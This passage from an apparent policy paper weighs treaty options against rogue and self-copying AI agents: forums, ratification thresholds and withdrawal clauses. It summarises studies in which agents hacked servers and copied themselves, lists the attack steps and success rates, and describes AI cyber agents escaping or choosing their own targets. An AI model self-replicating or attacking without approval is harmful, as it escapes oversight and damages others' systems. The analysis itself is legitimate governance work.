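If an agent had already spread around the world, even a lawful response might not work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or remove it. He thought the AI tools were somewhat more promising than the other two, but still speculative, and people might lose control of them too. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable, so prevention was most important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis.

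Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism doesn't extend to the duties in the draft article. If anything, his analysis supports them, because he suggests that coordinating in advance could make rapid local and national responses possible. But the draft ban on self-copying agents would forbid AI tools that spread without permission to hunt a rogue AI. The parties could write an emergency exception, but a state might use it to excuse an attack. Requiring the consent of each host state seems safer, though it would be slower.

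### Pressure on states outside the treaty

A state that refuses to join could become a refuge for prohibited agents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. Non-parties that could show they were complying were exempt. The others lost customers and suppliers, and the losses grew as more countries joined. Every UN member eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett credits much of this to the trade restrictions, which worked mainly as a threat.

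Parties to a treaty on AI agents could refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, though many agents don't need those chips. They could forbid their companies to rent computers from hosting firms in states that ignored shutdown requests. This would target the problem more closely, since those firms would lose honest customers. Or they could block internet traffic from those firms, which might stop some agents directly but would also cut off everyone else who used the same firms.

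Enforcement would be harder than under the Montreal Protocol. A customs officer can inspect a shipment of chemicals, but a company can buy computing from a non-party through a reseller in a third country. Non-parties might also suspect that the restrictions were meant to protect the parties' own cloud companies. Exempting non-parties that observe the ban would ease that suspicion. It would also suit a country that complies without joining, as the United States did with the ban on privateering.

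Trade pressure would work best on small states with a few careless hosting companies. It would hardly work on the United States or China, because most other countries depend on one or both for chips, cloud services or AI models. The Montreal Protocol had American support from the start.

Some host states would need help more than pressure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. A similar fund for AI agents could pay for a contact point and a few engineers in countries that would otherwise take weeks to answer a request.

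## Choosing the forum, the parties and the terms of entry

Before trade restrictions and aid can draw states into a treaty, governments have to decide where to negotiate it, which states are essential to it, how many must ratify it before it takes effect, and how a party may leave. The best recent evidence on the choice of forum comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, where most governments want a binding treaty but still do not have one after thirteen years.

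### Four routes to a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties. Any of them could block a ban, but one that passed would start with the support of the main military powers.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Such a vote does not bind any state, because each still decides whether to ratify. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 states in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

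Willing states can also work outside the UN. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines the following year, and 122 signed in December 1997. The United States attended the final talks, asked for an exception for Korea and left when the others refused. After talks on autonomous weapons failed in 2021, Human Rights Watch suggested taking the same route.

The fourth route starts with the states that matter most. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow in July 1963 and agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred states later joined, but France and China did not, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963.

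Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, chose this fourth route for their draft agreement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned research towards superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

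| Route | Speed | Breadth | The states that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum | Slow, and any party can stop it | Up to 128 parties in the weapons convention | In the room, with a veto |
| General Assembly majority | Quick once a text exists | Open to all 193 UN members | Can lose the vote and then stay out |
| Willing states | About 15 months for mines or cluster munitions | Over 160 parties at the mine ban's peak | Often absent |
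| United States and China first | Weeks if both want it, otherwise never | Two states, then whoever joins | Bound from the start |

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Parties to the weapons convention agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022.

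In 2023 the parties gave the experts the clearer task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations document (2025). The experts finished on 5 September 2026 with the non-binding text that defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. They cut some of its content to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others narrowed the text from international law in general to the laws of war. Russia and the United States also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026, in Ukrainian).

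Meanwhile, supporters had been building a majority in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and 156 to 5 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons, according to the Red Cross.

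These votes probably overstate support for a treaty, because a state can back a resolution without taking on any obligation. Support also falls when a resolution concerns the most sensitive weapons. In November 2025 the committee passed a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, but one on AI in nuclear command passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

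The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and immediately stalled. IBTimes UK reported that Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. Delegates never carried out the formal review of the convention. Talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November after hours of argument over a handful of words, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

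One of the disputed words was "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to have it in the mandate. The Los Angeles Times gives the replacement as "elaborate" and Yeni Şafak gives it as "develop", presumably because Yeni Şafak relied on a Swiss broadcaster's French report.

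The mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. The experts are to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and, in 2028, recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the experts must still work by consensus, so any party can refuse a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

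#### Who wanted binding rules, and why

Counts of the states that wanted binding rules differ partly because they were made on different dates. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of all parties. Halfway through the November conference the figure was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and press reports at the end put it at about 100. The "at least 50" in IBTimes UK refers to states demanding a strict timetable. Seven of the supporters (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to agree on a treaty within a year.

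They argued that autonomous weapons raise new problems because the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, which makes the danger to civilians hard to judge in advance. The UN human rights office also warned that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, those weapons could reach armed groups and criminals, A News reported. That argument is even stronger for AI agents, since anyone can download a published model.

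The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Opponents said the existing laws of war were enough. Washington instead proposed non-binding guidelines, which would have taken five years to draft. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a whole treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The American position has changed little since 2021, when the US delegation said a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible conduct. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that statement. It attributed American and Russian reluctance to the importance of the two countries' arms industries, and added that Russia traditionally avoids committing itself in advance.

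Reports of some other states' positions conflict. IBTimes UK, relying on the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among those demanding a timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (in Romanian), relying on The Guardian, lists both among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may have been willing to discuss a treaty while hoping for something weaker. Antena 3 also describes China as supportive of a new protocol, or at least open to one. China may have a narrow protocol in mind, since in 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it as favouring a prohibition on use only, which would leave states free to build the weapons.

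#### What the talks imply for AI agents

The weapons convention is a poor forum for a ban on self-copying agents. It covers conventional weapons, and its new mandate concerns the laws of war, which apply mainly during armed conflict. Neither the convention nor the mandate covers an agent that escapes from a company's test in peacetime. Parties could argue that a military agent is a weapon, but a ban on that basis would leave out the private agents that cause most of the problems.

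The convention's record is also discouraging. It has not restricted a new type of weapon since the mid-1990s, although its parties added a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded shells and bombs. The talks produced an agreed definition that drafters elsewhere can reuse, but they did not create any duties.

Losing Russia might also matter less for a treaty on AI agents than for one on weapons. According to Antena 3, diplomats told The Guardian that Russian delegates had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. Russia is a major military power, but it does not have the leading AI companies or most of the world's rented computers. A forum where Russia had no veto could still include the states where the main developers and most of those computers are based. Russia could still use self-copying agents against other countries, but a seat in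 the negotiations would not necessarily prevent that.

### What the declarations of 2026 offer

Governments produced several statements on AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them appears to prohibit any class of agents.

The most detailed is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The heads of state or government of nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) signed it on 9 November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Eleven days later the UN's technology envoy counted 17 states and 10 developers, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The most likely explanation is that others joined after the ceremony.

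The signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models, shared reports of serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment resembles the one-hour limit in the draft clause, but it does not cover an agent that has already escaped its developer's control. The text also recognises that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable when large-scale damage crosses borders, but leaves that question for later.

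Norway and Finland launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September with 22 signatories, including the president of the European Commission. By 20 November the UN counted 32 states plus the Commission, apparently because more states had signed. According to Biometric Update, the call invites states to explore an institution that could convene them when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could eventually become the forum for a ban, but the United States and China have not signed the call.

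The Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November had a wider invitation list and a more modest aim. Its organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. They expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a shared framework for managing AI risks. The UN envoy had said of it beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year, and that the summit's Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

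Bridgetown's subject still matters for enforcement. The UN envoy said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If a treaty required every host state to suspend an agent within 24 hours, many governments would not have the staff to comply.

Singapore has come closest to proposing a treaty. On 26 September its foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and institutions and add specific rules later. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and controls on chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later. A ban on self-copying agents could be the first protocol to Singapore's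 convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed Singapore's proposal and asked for a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update.

The Assembly's next opportunity is an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, intended to build political support for a global dialogue in May 2027. States could use it to gather sponsors for such a resolution, but they would have to adopt the resolution at a formal meeting.

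The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September and reached a spoken understanding in Shenzhen about military decisions. The channel could help either government explain that an agent had escaped rather than attacked, provided the other believed it, but it does not require either to stop building anything. In Geneva the American delegation mentioned the presidents' discussion of human control but still would not commit to a binding treaty, which suggests that Washington does not treat the understanding as a first draft of one.

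The campaign for AI red lines wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. With weeks left, there is no agreement, and no scheduled meeting looks able to produce one. Guterres had set the same deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and his term ends that day. The campaign helped put the subject on the agenda. According to the UN envoy, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

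### How many states before the treaty starts

A simple model shows how the number of ratifications needed for entry into force affects each government's decision to join.

Suppose there are twenty states. Joining costs a state 4, perhaps because it has to supervise its companies and delay some products. Each member's restraint gives every state 1, whether or not that state has joined, because fewer agents escape onto everyone's networks. With k members,

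> each member gets k − 4, and each outsider gets k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 16 | – |

Members gain only if at least five states join. If the treaty bound each state as soon as it ratified, no state would ratify first, because it would give up 4 to gain 1.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only with the fifth ratification. Once four states have ratified, the next one gets 5 − 4 = 1 if it ratifies. If it refuses, there will be no treaty and it gets 0, so it should ratify. The first four take little risk, since they owe nothing until a fifth state ratifies.

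A lower number fails. If the treaty started at three, the third state would be choosing between −1 and 0, and it would refuse.

A higher threshold of ten would give each member 6, but the threat to drop the treaty if one state refused would not be believable. If nine states had ratified, they would still gain 5 each by amending the clause and going ahead without the tenth. The tenth state can foresee this, so it has good reason to hold out and collect 9 as an outsider. With a threshold of five, the threat is believable because the remaining four would gain nothing by going ahead alone. The economist Scott Barrett used similar reasoning to explain why many environmental treaties attract few members when cooperation is expensive.

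Once the treaty starts, the other fifteen states have little reason to join. A state would get 2 as the sixth member but gets 5 by staying out. These free-riders do better than the members, and all twenty states together get 80, compared with 320 if everyone joined. A trade restriction would make joining the better choice if each outsider lost more than 3 from it. A fund that covered enough of the cost of joining would have the same effect.

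The model assumes that free-riders merely fail to help, but a state outside the treaty might also attract the developers and hosting customers that members turn away. If this cancelled half the benefit of each member's restraint, members would gain only with at least nine states in the treaty.

It also matters which states join. Suppose restraint by each of two leading AI states gives every state a benefit of 3 instead of 1. Those two would each gain 2 from a treaty between themselves, which is the case for starting with the United States and China. If each gave up 7 by joining, because their companies had the most to lose, they would need two ordinary members as well before they gained anything.

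Drafters cannot measure these benefits and drawbacks, so treaties use round numbers. A protocol to the weapons convention needs 20 states to enter into force, the cluster munitions ban needed 30, the mine ban 40 and the Chemical Weapons Convention 65. A starting date can also put pressure on a hesitant state. The United States ratified the chemical treaty four days before it entered into force in April 1997, partly because American companies would otherwise have faced trade restrictions and American officials would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate.

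A treaty can also name the states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Several have never ratified, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by at least 55 states, including rich countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It could take effect without the United States, which refused to join, but it then needed Russia, which did not ratify until 2004.

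For AI agents, a weighted rule seems better than a list of named states. Thirty states with hardly any data centres could do little to stop a self-copying agent, so the treaty might take effect only once thirty states that together host half of the world's rented computing capacity have joined. Somebody would have to measure that capacity, and the American share is so large that reaching half might be difficult without the United States.

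States could get around this by starting different duties at different times. The ban and the duty to suspend prohibited agents on their territory could start first, since both are useful even if only some hosts take part. Strict responsibility for agents that escape from companies' tests could wait until the United States and China had both ratified. A country such as France or Canada would then not have to accept unlimited claims over its AI companies while the governments of their largest competitors accepted none. If either the United States or China never ratified, that duty would not start, but the rest of the treaty could still take effect.

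### How a party may leave

The right to leave makes a treaty easier to join. A government that fears ending up in Finland's position, where a neighbour's invasion changed the value of a banned weapon, will hesitate to give the weapon up forever. If it cannot leave, it may also cheat in secret, which is worse for the other parties than an open departure. But an easy exit weakens the ban when the other parties are relying on it.

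The usual compromise is a period of notice. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Three months gave other governments little time to respond, and North Korea left with the nuclear facilities and expertise it had built up as a member. A state that left a ban on AI agents would probably need only days to use what it had kept.

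Longer notice helps only if the other parties can see what the departing state is doing, so inspections should continue until the notice expires. The state should also remain responsible for any agent launched from its jurisdiction while it was a party. Treaty law already preserves obligations that arose before a withdrawal, but an agent can keep copying itself for months afterwards, so the treaty should expressly cover those later copies.

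The entry number can also discourage departures if the treaty ends when membership falls below it. In the twenty-state model, a member of a five-state treaty gets 1. If it leaves, it gets 4 as an outsider if the other four carry on, but 0 if its departure ends the treaty, so in the second case it would rather stay. The drafters would have to write this rule into the text, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not by default end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to start it. The danger is that one government with a new leader could end the whole treaty. The rule also gives no protection against departures once membership is well above the minimum.

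The superintelligence draft relies less on notice of withdrawal than on letting parties take protective action against any state that builds a prohibited system, whether or not it belongs to the agreement. A state that left could therefore still face such action if it resumed the work. This makes some sense if, as Scher and his colleagues believe, a single superintelligent system could cause human extinction. A self-copying agent is less dangerous, and a similar clause could give a government an excuse to attack a country because an agent was running on a rented server there. Trade restrictions and the loss of access to shared incident reports seem more proportionate penalties for leaving.

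A draft article on entry and exit might read:

> (1) This treaty enters into force 90 days after thirty states that together host at least half of the world's rented computing capacity have ratified it. (2) Once the United States and China have both ratified, every party is responsible for agents that escape from tests, even if it was not at fault. Any party may accept this responsibility earlier. (3) A party may withdraw by giving twelve months' notice and its reasons. Inspections continue until the notice expires, and the party remains responsible for prohibited agents launched from its jurisdiction before then. (4) If the parties no longer meet the conditions in paragraph 1, the treaty ends after a year unless the remaining parties decide to continue it.

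Paragraph 4 is a compromise. The remaining parties could keep the treaty in force if it still benefited them, which makes the threat to end it less convincing. The year's delay would give them time to persuade the departing state to return or to find a replacement for it.

Willing states could negotiate the treaty without waiting for the experts in Geneva, then ask the General Assembly to endorse it. The Paris signatories are plausible hosts because they include several states with AI companies and have already named loss of control as a risk they want to reduce. Persuading the United States to join would be harder, but without it they might not reach half of the world's computing capacity.

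## Three candidate bans assessed

Drafters can use the five conditions to compare proposed bans before putting political effort into one. Three candidates cover most of the agents that worry governments: agents that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, state cyber agents that attack targets no person has approved, and agents that run without a registered person responsible for them. Each ban has to meet all five conditions, so a high rating on one condition cannot make up for a low rating on another.

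### Agents that copy themselves without permission

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks an agent would need to complete to replicate itself. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example through cloud companies' websites. They struggled to install copies on new computers and to keep access to those computers, and they could not yet do every part of the process.

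A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process at once:

1. They set up a target server with powerful AI chips and a website that had one common security flaw.
2. They told an agent on another computer to break into the server and install a copy there, and gave it no further help.
3. The agent had to find the flaw, steal login details, transfer the model and the program that runs its loop, and start the model.
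4. A run succeeded only if the newly installed model answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
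| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT agents copied a different model because their own weights are not public. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models. The figures exclude runs in which a model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts. In a separate trial, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next machine.

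The targets were easy, however. They had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each website stored login details for the server itself, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent where the target was. Air and colleagues think finding servers with suitable chips and weak security is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Anthropic looked at cheaper targets in a study it published on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat*, GLM-5.2, a large published model, spread to eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other published model that Anthropic tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic projected that models small enough for modest hardware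 could finish it by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests left out some security steps.

An agent can therefore copy itself to a poorly defended server if someone tells it to and gives it the target. There appears to be no public record of an agent that has kept itself running across strangers' computers. Agents also seem not to try unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an AI Security Institute finding that models made no spontaneous attempts to copy themselves in its tests, even as their measured ability to do so rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

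These results also bear on the draft duty for host states to suspend a prohibited agent within 24 hours. Suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour and easy targets never run out. If a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, one copy would become about 1,000 in a day, since (4/3)^24 ≈ 1,000. At a success rate of 6 per cent, which two of the Qwen models reached when they also had to launch the next attack, one copy would become about four. The deadline looks far too slow in the first case and adequate in the second. Anthropic estimated that a small model on cheap Android TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours just to get itself running on a new device. A 24-hour deadline would be fast enough there, but the boxes are in people's homes, where no hosting company monitors them.

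The draft clause on self-copying agents handles these cases fairly well, so definability is high. The experiment by Air and colleagues complies with the clause because they controlled every machine and could end the experiment. The same agent on a stranger's server would violate it. An agent that installs a different model, as GLM-5.2 did, is harder to classify. The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a related hypothetical agent that copies its instructions and memory but not its model. Under the clause, both count as copying if the new program continues the agent's task.

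Shared interest in this ban is medium. Nearly every state would benefit from fewer ownerless agents, but some intelligence services will want to keep agents that spread. Companies may also resist a treaty that is stricter than their own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards, but Air and colleagues report that both have since relaxed this policy.

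Verifiability is also medium. Moving about 119 gigabytes of model weights leaves traces, as do the copies. But companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, and inspectors would struggle to find an agent that had not yet spread.

The draft article on responsibility leaves a gap for published models, which weakens the condition that someone be held responsible. In these tests, every agent that copied its own model used a published one. China might want to keep the gap because of Qwen, and the United States has similar reasons because Google and Meta also publish models. This condition rates medium. The forum condition also rates medium, because Singapore's proposed convention could hold the ban but nobody has a mandate to negotiate it.

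If the ban failed, the most likely reason would be that agents built on published models had become so common that states could hide their own among them. The first sign would be host states closing a growing share of incident reports without naming an operator.

### State cyber agents that choose their own targets

A simple version of this ban might read:

> No party shall use an AI agent to damage or disrupt computer systems in another state unless a person has approved each target.

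In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) explain why such agents could be dangerous without being superintelligent. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or sabotage. In 2025 AI tools could already do each of the first six with little or no help. The last was harder, because an agent has to decide for itself what to do inside a network and when. Dubber and Lazar think the remaining work is mostly engineering.

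They expect states to build these agents for two reasons. Being able to cut off an enemy's electricity or water gives a government leverage. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet, which might appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would then push armed forces to deploy agents before testing them properly.

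If a military loses control of an armed robot, the robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent does not have this limit. Dubber and Lazar describe one that copies itself abroad, splits its model across many computers and stores spare pieces, so that the network repairs itself when defenders remove part of it. They concede that a model split this way would be slow. In Anthropic's experiment, 15 TV boxes sharing one model produced 0.39 tokens a second, roughly one word every three or four seconds. A state could use much better hardware, but an agent hiding on household devices would attack slowly for now.

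Dubber and Lazar propose three sets of remedies:

- To limit the spread of these agents, governments should keep them from leaking and not give them to proxies, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing related models.
- To detect and disable them, defenders should develop systems that spot unusual behaviour, decoy networks that trap an agent, and ways of feeding it corrupted data.
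- To limit the damage, operators of power and water systems should divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual controls and paper records.

Dubber and Lazar reject a ban. Cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and a state cannot show an inspector the software flaws it exploits without making them useless. Code also leaks, as it did in 2016 and 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that other attackers soon reused. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban might make defenders complacent. This is their weakest argument, since parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still issue gas masks. The argument about inspection is much harder to answer.

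Newer work also tends to recommend measures short of a ban. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the EU monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites a May 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could match sophisticated criminal groups and possibly intelligence agencies. *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the escapes of summer 2026 as warning shots and expects a similar failure in an agent built for real attacks to be much worse. It still recommends guardrails rather than a ban, including tests on simulated networks, approval by senior officials, a way to shut the agent down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower set of targets.

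The military case for keeping these agents is that they could work faster and on more targets than human hackers, and that rivals will use them anyway. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code software against about thirty targets. According to Just Security, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified systems, and in June the press reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy a model called Mythos for offensive operations. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have models with similar cyber abilities within a year, if it does not already.

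Some of this case survives the draft ban, because an agent could still work at full speed once an officer had approved its target. But Dubber and Lazar's main example shows that compliance depends on what "target" means. In it, a government tells its agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent picks the electoral commission, finds the server that holds the voter rolls, and wipes it eight days before the vote. This breaks the ban because no person chose the commission. If an officer had named the commission and left the rest to the agent, the government could claim to have complied.

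The Chinese operation would probably have been legal under the ban, because it was espionage and, by Anthropic's account, people had chosen the targets. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, but the ban would not cover them because they had no AI model. States could extend the ban to any program that selects its own targets. The ban's definability is medium, because the talks on autonomous weapons have produced usable wording.

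Shared interest in this ban is low. For the United States and probably China, the situation looks like deadlock in the payoff model, because each seems to value its own agents more than it fears the other's. That could change if a military lost control of an agent and it damaged systems in that military's own country.

Verifiability is also low. A foreign government cannot see whether an officer approved a target, and an agency could create the approval record afterwards. Investigators may not even be able to tell whether a state was involved. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that amateurs can now mount offensive operations with an agent's help, which gives a state more people to blame for its own operations.

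The ban does best on accountability, where it rates high because existing law makes a state responsible for any agent its military or intelligence services run. A victim still needs proof that one of those services ran the agent.

The UN's permanent talks on cybersecurity, which states agreed to create in 2025, are a poor forum because they work by consensus, as do the talks on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the November conference in Geneva, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

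The most likely failure is that human approval becomes a formality, with an officer approving thousands of targets at once. The first sign could come as early as ratification, if a state declared that approving an operation also approves every target the agent later selects.

A narrower agreement not to give autonomous cyber agents to proxies, as Dubber and Lazar recommend, might work better. It would resemble the 1856 ban on privateering, which let governments keep their navies. It would be almost as hard to verify as the full ban, but the major powers would give up less, and they have their own reasons to fear a proxy that loses control of an agent.

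### Agents without a registered responsible person

A ban on unregistered agents would leave most of the enforcement to the businesses that agents deal with:

1. An operator registers an agent, proves who it is and receives a digital certificate.
2. The agent presents the certificate when it opens an account, makes a payment or rents a server.
3. The bank or hosting company checks that the entry is still valid and turns the agent away if it is not.
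4. If the operator loses control, the registry cancels the entry and the agent loses access to those services.

This would give operators of honest agents a reason to register, much as a privateer needed a letter of marque to sell his prizes. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry in which each AI system would have a legal record tied to at least one identified person or organisation. A system would have to be registered to take part in the economy, and cancelling its registration is meant to work as a legal kill switch. They warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could cause broad economic instability, but they list testing their proposal in practice among the open questions.

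People have already experimented with agents that have their own money. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, an AI social media account. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and cryptocurrency from other people later took its holdings above $1 million. Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so he could have registered as the responsible person. A project called Moltbunker advertised hosting that would let agents run outside any person's direct control, which would make them closer to ownerless. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker as a likely cryptocurrency scam but says a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

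Checking whether an agent has a valid register entry is easy, but deciding which agents need one is harder. A company might start thousands of agents and shut each down after a few seconds, and a register of them all would be enormous and nearly useless. It would be more manageable to register operators instead, and only those whose agents can spend money, rent computers or enter other people's systems. The ban's definability is medium until drafters settle on such a limit.

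Shared interest among governments is medium. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, launched a group on identity for people and AI agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update. The group's work feeds into an ITU committee on security standards, which increased its projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. These projects cover identity, records that auditors can check, and ways to suspend an agent. However, supporting a standard commits a government to very little, and some governments may like registration mainly because it would show them who runs which agents.

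A party could test another's register by trying to cheat it. In a 2012 study, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Inspectors could run the same test on agent registers and publish the results. They would still miss agents that used stolen certificates or ran on their owners' computers, so verifiability is medium.

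The ban would help most with agents that start out with an honest owner. If a firm went bankrupt, its registry entry would show whom to contact, and a hobbyist could not escape responsibility by deleting his passwords. The ban would help much less with criminals, who would not register or would use a shell company. It therefore rates medium on "someone to answer".

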